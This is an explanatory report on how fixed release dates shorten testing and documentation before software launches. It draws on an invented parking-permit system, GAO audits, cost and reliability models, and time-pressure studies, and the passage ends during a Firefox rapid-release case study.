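# How fixed release dates affect testing and documentation before software and AI systems are deployed

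## Why a fixed date shortens testing and documentation first

A fixed release date is a launch date that an organisation sets before it has finished testing a system and does not make conditional on the results. Governments set one when they name the day on which citizens will start to use a new online service, suppliers when they sign a contract with a delivery date, and companies, including AI developers, when they announce a product that is not yet ready. If development then falls behind and the date holds, the organisation tends to shorten the end of the project, when the remaining work is testing the system and writing the documents released with it.

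Projects often fall behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reported for several decades that federal computing projects too often run late and over budget. It repeated this finding in *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025).

### The order of work

Most software projects pass through the same stages. The buyer and future users state what the system must do (the requirements). Engineers decide which parts it will have and how those parts will exchange data (the design). Programmers build the parts, then join them to each other and to outside systems (integration). Testers try out the result. Shortly before launch, senior managers review the test results and formally decide whether to release or wait (the go/no-go decision).

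Testers can check the requirements for gaps and write down their planned tests early, but they cannot run a program before it is written. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2024) notes that when a project's stages run in sequence, programmers usually write the code in the later phases, so testers typically cannot run it early. The software often has to pass one level of tests before the next can begin, so a late start also delays the levels that follow.

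The testing window is the calendar time between when a system is ready to be tested and when it is released. If the release date is fixed, each day of delay in building the system shortens the window by a day.

Many teams now work in short cycles and test each new piece as they finish it, which helps but does not remove the problem. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers on what happens when developers feel short of time for a task. One of those papers found time pressure even in teams that worked in short cycles, once they had fallen behind. Of the papers reviewed, 17 dealt with quality assurance (testing, integration and fixing defects) and only two with requirements. The review suggests this is because quality assurance is the last step before release and therefore closest to the most important deadline.

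### What each kind of test can find

In an invented example, a city is replacing the system residents use to buy parking permits. The new system has to look up each address in the city's register, take a card payment, and send the permit to parking wardens' handheld devices.

**Unit tests** check one part of a system by itself, and programmers normally run them while they build. A programmer can use one to find that the fee for a six-month permit is wrong and see at once which lines of code caused the error. **Integration tests** check how the parts work together. For example, the payment part might send amounts in pence while the permit part reads them as pounds. Each part passes its own unit tests, and the fault appears only when they run together.

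**System tests** cover the whole product, including its speed and security. Testers might find that the site stalls when five thousand residents try to renew on the same morning, a problem they could not have found by testing any single part.

**End-to-end testing** means running the whole connected system through complete real tasks. *Defense Computers*, GAO's 1999 review of how the US military was preparing its computers for the year 2000, defines the aim as checking that the systems supporting one core function of an organisation work together as they should. Unit, integration and acceptance tests should come first. In the parking example, a tester would buy a permit on a Friday evening, park, and wait for a warden. If the wardens' devices fetch new permits only on Mondays, the tester gets a fine even though every part meets its specification.

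**Acceptance tests** have the people who will use a system try it out, and they are the best way to find out that the requirements were wrong. For example, a resident who moved in last week may be unable to buy a permit because they are not in the address register yet. The US Education Department used such tests for the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), the form students use to apply for government grants and loans. After a troubled launch in December 2023, the department had students try out the next year's form in advance. GAO reported in *Gaps in Federal Student Aid Contract Oversight and System Testing* (September 2025) that officials said they found and fixed about 30 defects this way. Most of these had stopped students from moving forward in the form, and the officials did not think they would have found them without engineers in the room watching.

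**Regression testing** means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether something that worked has broken. Programmers who repair the Monday problem may break the payment part without knowing it. Testers also need to confirm that the repair itself works. ISTQB notes that when time or money is short, testers may only repeat the steps that first produced the failure. This is quick, but it leaves users to find any side effects.

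End-to-end and acceptance tests need a nearly finished system. A manager who is short of time can ask for more unit tests during development, but residents can't try a new permit system until it runs.

### The documents that belong to a release

The **test plan** comes first and lists what the team will test, who is responsible, and which conditions must hold before each round of tests starts and ends. Testers work from it, and managers use it to judge whether the team has done what it planned. The **traceability record** links each requirement to the tests that check it and to their results. An auditor can use it to see whether anyone tested a given requirement, and a programmer about to change something can use it to see which tests to repeat.

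**Test results** and the **list of known defects** matter most to the people who make the go/no-go decision, because they have little else to judge by. Help-desk staff also need the defect list. If they know that recent movers cannot buy permits, they can offer callers a paper form instead of telling them to try again. **User and operator guides** are for residents, wardens, and the technicians who will have to restart the system at night. For AI models, developers put much of this information into a single system card.

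The documents all have to match the version that goes live. Some of the writing can start early, but nobody can complete the list of known defects or check the user guide against the final screens until the last fixes are made. The documents are therefore finished even later than the tests.

### Where fixed dates come from

When a legislature writes a start date into a statute, the agency in charge can move it only by persuading the legislature to amend the law, which is slow, or by missing the date in public, which is embarrassing. The project manager usually has no control over either.

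A buyer and supplier can change a date in their contract if both agree, though the side asked for the change may want money or extra work in return, and how much varies a good deal. In April 2023 the Education Department modified its contract for the new student-aid system, extending the development period from September to December of that year.

No court enforces a release date that was only promised publicly, but moving it can damage the reputation of whoever made the promise. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in September 2024, after the failed launch, the education secretary pledged in a letter to college presidents that the next form would be ready in October. The department began trials with limited groups of students on 1 October and opened the form to anyone interested on 18 November. A promise leaves more room for a phased release like this than a statute does.

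A release date set in response to a competitor's launch is in theory the easiest to move, because the company's executives need nobody's permission. They keep to it because they fear losing customers or attention to the rival, though they can only guess how much they would lose. The rival may also bring its own launch forward, which makes the date earlier without reducing the work. Kuutila and colleagues include this type of outside business deadline among the causes of unrealistic schedules they collected.

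Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, when programs that stored years as two digits might have taken "00" for 1900, so planners had to schedule backwards from that date. *Beat the Clock* (1999), a Route Fifty article for government computing managers, reports GAO's advice that agencies would need at least a year to do the final phase, checking and installing repaired systems, adequately. By July 1999, the US military had less than six months left to finish its end-to-end tests. Government Executive's *GAO: Defense Y2K testing meets standards* (1999) quotes the auditors' warning that the department had no room for major delays and no time to redo incomplete tests. An immovable date therefore does not have to shorten testing, provided that planners reserve the time early and earlier stages do not use it up.

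An organisation can instead release on stated conditions. It writes down what the system must achieve in tests, and launches when the system has done so. The US Department of Defense, in its *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025), a manual for people who test military software, wants testers to help define the smallest version worth putting into service, including testable criteria for doing so. The release date is then a forecast, which makes planning harder for people who need a firm date. Colleges have to plan when they will send out aid offers, and a city has to tell residents when their old permits expire. Many projects have both a date and a list of conditions. For these projects, it matters whether the organisation moves the date or relaxes the conditions at the go/no-go meeting when it can't meet both.

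### What managers can do about a delay

When development runs late, managers can move the date, cut features, add people, or cut testing. They can also combine these, as the Education Department did with its student-aid system. It first moved the launch from October to December 2023. In November, with the work still behind schedule, it decided to launch with only some of the planned functions. It then launched without testing the system with actual students, parents or colleges because, officials said, there wasn't enough time.

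The drawbacks of the first three choices show up quickly. Before the department moved its date, it had to brief its leadership and the Executive Office of the President, and then it had to tell the public. Every user can notice missing features. Extra staff cost money and may not help. Kuutila and colleagues cite the engineer Frederick Brooks's rule from the 1970s that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers have to learn the system, and the people who must teach them are already behind.

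A team can cut tests without announcing it, and often without permission from anyone outside the project. On launch day, the system looks the same as it would if the team had run every planned test.

Software may even look better when a team cuts testing short. ISTQB's first testing principle is that testing can show that defects are present but never that none remain. A team that tests for half the planned time will therefore probably bring a shorter list of known defects to the go/no-go meeting, which looks like good news. Only the traceability record and the test results would show managers how much the team had left out, and those are among the documents that teams neglect when time runs out. In the student-aid case, GAO could not tell from many of the records whether anyone had run the tests.

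The effects of cutting testing short appear after release, when users encounter escaped defects (faults that testing missed). Much of the burden falls on people who had no say in the decision, such as applicants and help-desk staff.

Cutting testing short is not always a mistake, because no team can test everything. Researchers have built formal models of when to stop. But when the release date is fixed, the stopping point depends on how late the programmers finish rather than on how many defects remain.

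### A calendar example

Suppose the city has announced the day on which its permit system will open, and has planned 46 working days of testing before it. Building overruns by 20 days. The date holds, so 26 days remain, a cut of 43%. This is one plausible way for the test manager to spend them (all the numbers are invented):

| Work in the testing window | Days planned | Days after the overrun |
|---|---|---|
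| Integration tests | 8 | 8 |
| System tests, including speed and security | 10 | 8 |
| First repairs and regression tests | 6 | 5 |
| End-to-end tests with register, bank and wardens | 8 | 3 |
| Trial with residents | 5 | 0 |
| Second repairs and full regression tests | 5 | 1 |
| Final documents and go/no-go meeting | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **46** | **26** |

The cut is uneven, which the average does not show. Integration tests, system tests and the first repairs keep 21 of their 24 days, while everything after them keeps 5 of 22, a loss of 77%. This can happen even if the manager does not think residents matter less than money. Integration tests have to come first because nothing else works until the parts can exchange data, and by the time the work for residents is due to start, the days have been used up.

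The city may well also need more testing than it planned. Programmers who are 20 days late have probably hurried, and a system with many defects takes longer to test. Kuutila and colleagues cite Ebert and Jones, two specialists in software measurement, who observed that delays typically appear during testing for this reason. The programmers will also have skipped some checks before the testing period starts. In one interview study that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed, developers under time pressure began to skip unit tests, code reviews (in which a colleague reads new code) and documentation.

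When only one day is left for documentation, someone records each test result as just a pass or a fail. The traceability record stops at the version before the final fixes. The user guide still shows the old screens, and the list of known defects includes nothing about people who have recently moved house, because none of them ever tried the system.

The city could have saved some of these days by starting tests sooner. The Department of Defense recommends automated tests that run every time a programmer changes something, because they catch many faults while the software is still being built. Testers could also have started joining the finished parts during the 20-day overrun. ISTQB favours early testing too, but warns that it doesn't justify neglecting later testing, and that even a highly automated project needs people to test the system by hand from the user's side. The city's schedule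 had five days for this manual testing, and all five were lost.

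## What scheduling and release models predict

The city could also have tried to recover the 20 days by hiring more programmers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks explained why this often fails. He had managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360, and he wrote the book to work out why it came out late, cost several times its estimate and did not perform well until several releases after the first.

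### Adding people to a late project

Brooks argues that ten people can pick cotton ten times as fast as one because they don't need to talk to each other. Programmers have to coordinate because their parts of the program must fit together. If each programmer has to coordinate with every other, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to keep in agreement, which is three pairs for a team of three and 21 for a team of seven.

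His example is a job of 12 person-months, planned for three people over four months. The first month's work takes two months. If the manager underestimated only that part, nine person-months remain with two months to go. That requires four and a half people, so the manager hires two more. One experienced programmer spends the third month training them, which leaves only two people making progress. After that, five people have one month left to do seven person-months of work.

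Brooks concluded that the product would be as late as if the manager had hired nobody. By his figures alone, though, five people would finish about 4.4 months after the start, while the original three would have needed five months. The rest of the delay has to come from redividing the work, which wastes some of what the team has already done, and from longer system testing. Brooks quantified neither effect. He admitted that he was oversimplifying "outrageously" when he stated his law, and in the preface to the 1995 edition he remarked on how few of the book's propositions anyone had since proved or disproved.

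The book also recommends giving half the schedule to testing. Brooks allotted a third to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter to testing the whole system. Few of the conventionally planned projects he examined had planned for that much testing, but most spent half their schedule on it in the end, and many were on schedule until system testing began. Managers who allow too little time for testing therefore tend to find out just before delivery. Brooks warned that unless they reschedule or formally cut the work, it gets "silently trimmed by hasty design and incomplete testing".

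### Paying for a shorter schedule

Cost models estimate how much more effort a project takes if it has to finish sooner. The best known is COCOMO (Constructive Cost Model), which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. It estimates effort in person-months from the size of the program and ratings of factors such as the team and its tools, then uses that effort to calculate a normal schedule. Shortening the schedule raises the effort estimate by a multiplier. In the 1981 version, a 25% cut raised it by 23%.

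COCOMO II, the version that researchers fitted to 161 industry projects in 2000, raises estimated effort by 43% for the same cut. The average team must then be nearly twice as large (1.43/0.75 ≈ 1.9), because more work has to fit into fewer months. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) applies the 43% figure to rebuilding a software product, and adds a one-in-six chance that the build takes about 1.7 times as long as estimated.

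Lawrence Putnam's model, which the company QSM sells as SLIM, predicts a much steeper penalty for shortening the schedule. Putnam and Thayer claimed that effort varies roughly with the inverse fourth power of development time, and that a substantial amount of data supported this. Cutting the schedule by a quarter would multiply effort by 1/0.75⁴, or about 3.2. QSM gives an example in which a 10% shorter schedule raises effort by over 50% and defects by over 25%. The fourth-power formula gives a 52% increase in effort for that cut, so QSM's effort figure may well come from the model and not be separate evidence for it.

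The models also differ on how extra time affects effort. It raises effort in the 1981 COCOMO, makes no difference in COCOMO II, and lowers effort in Putnam's model.

Project records don't fit any of these models neatly. Kuutila and colleagues describe Jeffery's early comparison of 47 projects, which found that effort could rise or fall when the schedule changed. Kitchenham found the results so mixed that she thought the assumptions behind all the models were probably invalid. A later study by Hussain and colleagues, however, found that projects with highly compressed schedules took more effort.

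Part of the trouble may be that schedule compression is recorded inaccurately. In *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, Yang, Chen and colleagues divided the actual duration of each of 161 projects by COCOMO II's estimate, then compared the result with the compression reported for the project. Only 26 matched. Of the 99 projects reported as having a normal schedule, 14 had one, and 19 had finished in less than 77% of the estimated time. Yang and her co-authors attributed the mismatches to optimism and guesswork, though errors in COCOMO's own estimates could explain some of them. Their analysis suggested an effort penalty of 94% for the most compressed projects, and 62% in a second set that partly overlapped with the first. The official 43% looks low beside either figure, but the two differ too much to give much confidence in a replacement.

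For a project with a fixed date, COCOMO's more serious limit is that it does not estimate quality. It estimates the effort needed to finish all the planned work sooner, including tests. An organisation that keeps its date without adding that effort has to leave out some of the work. Kuutila and colleagues tabulate 14 cost and simulation models, of which eight assume that compressing the schedule raises effort and two assume that it lowers effort. Only six include an assumption about quality, and all six assume that compression reduces it.

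### Errors that nobody has found yet

One of those six is a system dynamics simulation that Tarek Abdel-Hamid developed with Stuart Madnick. In this type of model, quantities such as the work remaining, the number of staff and the pressure on them change over time and affect each other. Work with an unnoticed error, which modellers call undiscovered rework, counts as finished. It returns to the remaining work only when a reviewer or tester finds the error.

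Until an error is found, other people may build on the faulty work. MIT OpenCourseWare's course materials for *System Project Management* include a simple model in which an error in past work creates an error in current work. Suppose programmers build the permit system in 100 pieces and get 80% of them right when they start from sound work. Ten of the first 50 pieces will contain errors. If reviewers find and correct these at once, the next 50 will also have ten. If the reviewers skip that check, a fifth of the next 50 will rest on faulty pieces, and only 64% of them will be right (0.8 × 0.8). The team will then report that it has finished building, but the testers will have 28 faulty pieces to find instead of ten.

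In Abdel-Hamid's model, schedule pressure makes this worse because it raises the error rate without making the team any faster. Progress reports count the faulty pieces as done, so they look good until testers find the errors. The team then has more work to finish by the same deadline, which adds to the pressure and leads to more mistakes in the repairs.

In *Investigating the Cost/Schedule Tradeoff in Software Development*, Abdel-Hamid (1990) used the model for three experiments. In one, he shortened and lengthened the schedule by different amounts and compared the total cost in person-days. In another, he examined managers who unintentionally compress a project's schedule because they underestimate its size. In the last, he varied managerial commitment to see how it changed the final cost and completion date.

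Results like these depend on what the modeller puts in. Abdel-Hamid based his model on interviews, and software managers reviewed it. According to the MIT materials, modellers first set the strength of each effect by "common sense" and only later check it, for instance by fitting the model to data. Kuutila and colleagues also describe a model by Pfahl in which pressure both speeds up the work and introduces defects. His simulated projects could finish early or late, depending on which effect was stronger. The simulations are more useful for explaining why problems appear so late than for predicting how large they will be.

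### Shortcuts that managers cannot see

Developers in the rework simulation make mistakes unintentionally, but Robert Austin of Harvard Business School studied developers who knowingly cut quality. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a news release from a society for operations research, retells one of his cases. A team installing software in a new manufacturing plant fell behind and, to meet the deadline, took a shortcut that the developers knew would eventually crash the system. They expected their part in it to be less obvious by then. The system crashed a few months later, and the unplanned shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

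*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models developers' choices under deadline pressure as a game. It uses an agency model, which describes what happens when one person relies on another whose actions they can't observe. In Derek Jones's account of the game on his software engineering blog, a developer with an impossible deadline can do the work properly and ask for more time, which they fear will count against them at promotion. Or they can lower the quality and risk a later penalty, whose size depends on whether the other developer in the game does the same.

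Managers usually try to prevent shortcuts by adding slack to the estimate before setting the deadline. Fewer developers then run late, but the few who do will stand out, so admitting they are late hurts them more.

In an invented example, a developer who takes a shortcut faces a penalty of 4 points in expected trouble later. The penalty for asking for more time is 6 points if one colleague in ten does it, 5 if three in ten do, and 2 if seven in ten do. With generous deadlines, one developer in ten runs late and takes the shortcut. If the manager tightens the deadlines a little, three run late and all three take it. If the manager makes them so tight that seven run late, all seven ask for more time instead.

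Austin therefore advised managers to keep two sets of dates. They should add time to the raw estimates for planning and subtract time from the best estimates to set developers' targets, knowing that developers will often miss those targets.

A fixed release date is compatible with this advice as long as the plan has time in reserve, because developers can then miss an internal target without damaging their reputations. Once an overrun uses up the reserve, no manager on the project can grant an extension, and anyone who asks for one is in effect asking the organisation to break its public promise. The incentives in Austin's model then favour shortcuts by testers as well as programmers, since it is hard to catch a tester who runs half of a test and records a pass.

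Austin's argument assumes that missing a deadline becomes less embarrassing when many people miss theirs. The argument was formal, and *Impact of time pressure on software quality* reports the first tests of it on people, in two laboratory experiments.

### When to stop testing

The city could, at least in principle, use the Goel-Okumoto model, a simple model from software reliability research, to work out how much testing is enough. None of the earlier models can be used for this.

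Let a be the total number of faults that testers would expect to find if they went on for ever, and m(t) the number they expect to have found by day t. Goel and Okumoto assumed that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still hidden:

dm/dt = b(a − m)

Here b is the fraction of the hidden faults that testers find per day. Nobody has found anything on day 0, so m(0) = 0. Solving the equation, as *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) does, gives:

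m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

After t days of testing, a·e^(−bt) faults are still hidden, and testers are finding ab·e^(−bt) a day, where a is the number of faults hidden at the start and b is the daily detection rate per hidden fault. Testers find many faults at first and fewer each day after that.

Now let c1 be the cost of fixing a fault before release, c2 the cost of one that users meet after release, and c3 the cost of a day of testing. If users eventually meet every fault that remains, the total cost of stopping on day T is:

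C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T

Another day of testing costs c3 and saves c2 − c1 for each fault that it brings to light. It is worth continuing until the day's savings fall to the day's cost. Setting the derivative of C(T) to zero gives the same condition:

ab·e^(−bT) = c3/(c2 − c1)

Suppose the permit system has 200 faults and testers find 5% of the undiscovered ones each day (a = 200, b = 0.05). A fix costs $1,000 before release and $10,000 after it, and a day of testing costs $9,000. The right-hand side is then 9,000/9,000 = 1, so testers should stop when they are finding one fault a day. They start at ten a day and reach one after ln(10)/0.05 ≈ 46 days, which is the window the city had planned. About 20 faults are left.

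After 26 days about 54.5 faults are left, and testers are still finding 2.7 a day. Releasing then saves 20 days of testing, worth $180,000. But users will meet about 34.5 more faults, and each costs $9,000 more than it would have before release. That adds about $310,000, so keeping the date costs the city a net $130,000 or so.

Keeping the date might still be right, because delay also has costs. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) notes that c3 can include the cost of missing a delivery date. If each day of postponement cost the city a further $15,500, perhaps in lost fees and staff to run the old system, day 26 would be the right time to stop testing. At $81,000 or more, the rule would call for no testing at all. A city that refuses to postpone by even a day is acting as if delay costs more than $15,500 a day.

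The late start may also have changed a, the number of faults in the code. If hurried programmers left 300 faults instead of 200, the best time to stop testing would move from day 46 to day 54.

According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the model assumes that every fault has the same constant chance of discovery and that programmers repair each one instantly and perfectly. Both assumptions are too simple. The end-to-end tests and the trial with residents, which the city cut short or dropped, can find faults that 26 days of other tests would never reveal, and repairs also create new faults. For both reasons, $130,000 is probably an underestimate.

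### Releasing early and patching later

The best time to stop testing depends heavily on what a fault costs after release. The table shows the example with only that cost changed.

| Cost of a fault after release | Best day to stop testing | Faults left on that day | Loss from releasing on day 26 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2 | 180 | $90,000 (too much testing) |
| $5,000 | 30 | 45 | $3,500 |
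| $10,000 | 46 | 20 | $130,000 |
| $100,000 | 94 | 2 | $4.6 million |

If repairs after release are cheap, a fixed date that cuts testing short does little harm and may even help. Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang made the economic case for early release in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). A software company can produce and patch each additional copy of its program for almost nothing. Writing the patch costs the same however many customers receive it, so a company with a larger market has a stronger incentive to release early, with more bugs, and repair them later.

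The model also predicts that a company without competitors will release its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Customers lose something when a useful program is late, even if the delay improves it. In a working-paper version, Arora and colleagues (2003) added a competitor. The firm whose product was worth more to customers then always released earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more bugs at first, but customers could use it sooner and the firm invested more in patches.

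This is a good argument for much ordinary software. If the city's website shows the wrong office hours, someone can correct the page for everyone in a few minutes, so delaying the launch to look for such mistakes would be foolish.

### Where patching later fails

A patch stops a fault from doing further damage but often can't reverse the damage already done. The city can refund a parking fine, but it can't undo the disclosure of a home address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. For a fault like that, the cost of a repair is the wrong value for c2, and it's hard to say what number should replace it.

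Patches may also fail to reach the people who need them. *The Attack of the Clones* studied how 8.4 million computers received patches for 1,593 security vulnerabilities in ten popular Windows programs. A computer may have several installations that contain the same faulty code, and its owner may patch only one. The machine then remains open to attack, although the owner typically believes the problem is solved.

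The release rule also assigns every fault the same cost, which hides the rare ones that cost far more. Suppose one of the 200 faults in the permit system exposes everyone's card details and would cost $5 million after release, while the other 199 cost $10,000 each. Testers have a 27% chance of missing it if they stop on day 26, and a 10% chance if they continue until day 46. That difference adds about $860,000 to the expected loss from releasing early, more than six times the $130,000 in the original calculation. Including this one fault in the average moves the best stopping day from 46 to about 73.

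In practice nobody would know that the fault was there. A manager who estimates c2 from past projects will usually have records of many cheap faults but no disasters, so the estimate will tend to be too low. The rule also minimises the average cost, so it does not account for the possibility that a single $5 million loss would bankrupt a city.

Finally, the person who chooses the release date may not bear the consequences of the faults. This depends partly on who runs the software. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) explains that a vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects when it runs the program for its customers than when they run it themselves. Someone who buys a program can at least decide whether having it early is worth the bugs, but a resident who needs a parking permit can't get one from another supplier.

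Suppose that $6,000 of the $10,000 cost of each fault falls on residents, through wrongful fines and mornings spent at the permit office, and $4,000 falls on the city. If the city counts only its own costs, under the rule it should stop testing after about 24 days, with 60 faults left. Its managers could then conclude that the 26 days they have are two more than they need.

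## Experiments and company studies of time pressure

The calculations for the parking-permit system assumed that testers find faults at the same rate however little time they have. But people may work faster when time is short, in which case testers might find more faults in the city's 26 days than calculated. Researchers have studied this by giving students the same task with and without time pressure, by comparing finished projects, and by asking the people who worked on them what happened.

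### Testing against the clock

*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 54 students at Aalto University in Finland. The students received written requirements for a cash machine in the first session and an online shop in the second. Their task was to write test cases from the requirements and list any defects they noticed, such as a missing rule for what happens when the machine runs out of money. One group worked under time pressure in the first session and the other group in the second. The two sessions produced 97 observations.

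There was no time limit, but students under pressure earned more credit for finishing sooner. The researchers multiplied these students' marks by 1.8 if they took five minutes, by 1 if they took 45 minutes, and by 0.2 if they took 85 minutes. The credit at stake was only 3.6% of the course total.

| Average result | With time pressure | Without time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found in the requirements | 4.32 | 4.77 |
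| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Test-case score (inputs, outputs and distinct situations covered) | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

Students under time pressure found 37% more defects per hour and scored 43% more per hour on test cases. Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of results within them, was 0.650 for defects and 1.279 for test cases. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

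Pressure made no statistically significant difference to the totals, so chance could easily explain gaps of that size. The students found 9% fewer defects under pressure, but the margin of error runs from a small gain to a medium-sized loss, so the result can't rule out harm. Students who took longer also tended to find more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that if pressure reduced the number of defects found, it did so because students spent less time looking, not because they got worse at it.

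Both tasks were early paperwork that a late build hardly affects, which limits what a manager with a fixed release date can learn from the result. The researchers also didn't record how serious the defects were or how clearly the students described them, and they acknowledged that a junior colleague might find hurried test cases harder to use.

In 2013, Mäntylä and Itkonen studied work closer to the end of a project by having students test software by hand. With a time limit, each student found fewer defects in total but more per hour. Mäntylä later put the gain in efficiency at 71%. Kuutila and colleagues explain in their review that this gain comes from combining the results of several hurried testers, who would find that many more defects for the same total effort. Somebody then has to sort out the duplicates. The two groups had also worked under unequal conditions, which Mäntylä and his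 co-authors named as a weakness when they designed the 2014 experiment.

The 2013 result suggests that adding testers could partly avoid the delays Brooks's law predicts, because testers who work independently don't need to coordinate as much as programmers do. A city with 26 days left could therefore bring in more testers, but it would still have to find and pay them, and they couldn't begin end-to-end tests any earlier.

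People can't speed up every task. Topi and colleagues asked participants to write database queries within different time limits. Those with less time wrote fewer correct queries overall and no more per minute. Mäntylä and colleagues think the type of task explains the difference. Someone looking for defects tries to find as many as possible, whereas a query is useful only if it is correct. They advise against time pressure for complex work such as programming an encryption algorithm.

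Experience may matter as well. Students who had worked in software development found 4.8 defects under pressure and 4.2 without it, while the others found 4.1 under pressure and 5.1 without it. This difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but studies of golfers, chess players and accountants have also found that experts cope better with time pressure than novices.

### What hurried testers overlook

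*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) examined which tests people choose, since a count of tests or defects shows little about this. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In testing, it means mostly checking that a program does what its specification describes. A biased tester of the permit system would enter valid addresses and never try one with the flat number in the wrong box.

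The researchers combined the results of an experiment in Oulu, Finland, with those of three repetitions. In the combined results, testers showed the bias and time pressure made it significantly stronger, but the results differed between sites. Salman and colleagues suggest automating the tests for expected cases and having people design the tests for unexpected ones. Otherwise, a hurried team could write as many tests as it had planned and still check a narrower range of behaviour.

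Testers under time pressure may not notice when they have done less. *Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* (2018) describes two experiments with 87 graduate students, in which the researchers measured the percentage of test cases each student correctly identified. Time pressure significantly affected this percentage but not the students' ratings of their own performance, and the researchers concluded that the students overestimated themselves. Managers who ask hurried testers whether they covered enough may therefore be misinformed, even if the testers answer honestly.

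Something similar may happen to auditors, who also check details against rules. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) describes a Swedish survey that linked tight time budgets to poorer audits, but not to lower well-being among the auditors.

Two other experiments had more encouraging results. According to Kuutila and colleagues, Park's team found that people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news, and Lee's team found them less inclined to continue a troubled project. Austin's model, in which developers hide their shortcuts, would suggest the opposite. However, the developers in his model fear for their promotion, while people in an experiment usually risk little by speaking up.

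### Company projects

Kuutila and colleagues selected their 102 papers from 5,414 search results. They then compared the papers that reported statistical tests of outcomes measured in experiments or company projects. Seven papers found that time pressure made work more efficient, two found that it raised efficiency up to a point and then lowered it, and two found that it made work less efficient. Nine papers found that quality declined under time pressure, while three found that it improved on at least one measure.

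The reviewers deliberately set no threshold for statistical significance, so this count gives weak and strong results equal weight. Of the nine papers that found lower quality, seven have at least one result that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The reviewers also warn that studies that find no effect may be harder to publish.

"Efficient" also means different things in different papers. In experiments, it usually means more defects found or more correct work done per hour. In company data, it means a project took less calendar time or fewer working hours. A project that drops a third of its tests will also take fewer hours, so the company figures can't show whether people worked faster or left work out.

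Researchers tend to cite Nan and Harter's study of 66 projects for the view that moderate pressure works best. Nan and Harter measured schedule pressure as the share of the estimated time that the customer had negotiated away, so a cut from 100 days to 80 counted as 20% pressure. The view holds for their other measure, budget pressure. Tighter budgets went with shorter projects and less effort up to a point, after which the relationship reversed. They found no such turning point for schedule pressure. Tighter schedules went with shorter projects and less effort throughout, though the evidence on effort was weaker.

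Kuutila and colleagues classify Nan and Harter's figures on defects as showing lower quality under schedule pressure and higher quality under budget pressure. Both findings are simple correlations that don't account for other differences between the projects. The measure of pressure also reflects only what the two sides agreed at the start. If development later overran and the testers lost three weeks, the recorded schedule pressure would not change.

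Other company studies disagree about defects. Cataldo studied more than 200 projects at one global organisation, according to the earlier review by Kuutila and colleagues. The expected number of defects was 47% higher at the top of his time-pressure scale than at the bottom. He measured pressure by how unevenly a team completed its tasks from month to month, so the difference may partly reflect poor organisation. Hale and colleagues compared hurried and normal projects at another company and did not find significantly more defects in the hurried ones.

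An analysis of defects at a telecommunications company attributed 40% of them to time pressure. The share was 70% for faulty or inefficient algorithms and 17% for missing or wrong functions. This fits the idea that time pressure does the most harm to work that has to be exactly right.

Verner and colleagues found that the delivery date had affected the development process in 93% of the failed projects they examined, and that the organisation had underestimated the project in 81%. They also reported that overly aggressive dates had led teams to omit quality-assurance work in six of eight projects, which then failed. The 93% figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for successful projects, because delivery dates may affect nearly all projects, including those that go well.

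Shah, Harrold and Sinha collected the experiences of test teams at outsourcing vendors. According to a summary by Mäntylä and colleagues, people saw both good and bad in time pressure, and test teams felt more of it than other teams did. This would be expected if testers absorb delays from earlier stages of a project. Kuutila and colleagues cite research in which testers and developers talked less when time was short, which is when testers most need to know what has changed.

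Staudenmayer and colleagues describe a large software company that added buffer periods to its schedule. After several weeks of development, programmers stopped coding and had no tasks assigned in advance. They used the time to review the project and deal with problems and new requirements. Teams with buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates.

### Firefox's six-week calendar

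In 2011, Mozilla began releasing its Firefox web browser on a fixed schedule, partly to compete with Google Chrome. Firefox 4 had come out 14 months after the previous major version. The new schedule started with version 5, and Mozilla was soon publishing a major version every six weeks. Each release had a fixed date but flexible content.

Each version spent six weeks in each of three channels before its general release. The first channel, nightly, had about 100,000 users, mostly developers and contributors. Aurora came next, with about one million users, and then beta, with about ten million. When a version moved from nightly to aurora, Mozilla disabled any feature that needed more work and left it for the next version. A feature that missed the date was therefore delayed by weeks, where it might once have waited a year. Because the versions overlapped, users received a new one every six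 weeks even though each had spent 18 weeks in the channels.

In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues studied how this affected testing. They analysed 312,502 test runs from 2006 to 2012, covering 1,547 system tests, most of them manual. They also interviewed a Mozilla quality-assurance engineer by email.

| Measure | Versions 2 to 4 | Versions 5 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
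| Different tests run on a major version | Almost 1,100 for version 4 | 270 for version 5, falling to 100 for version 12 |
| Median test runs per day | 51 | 127 |
| Registered testers in total | 6,010 | 105 |
| Operating systems tested | 12 to 17 | 9 for most versions |

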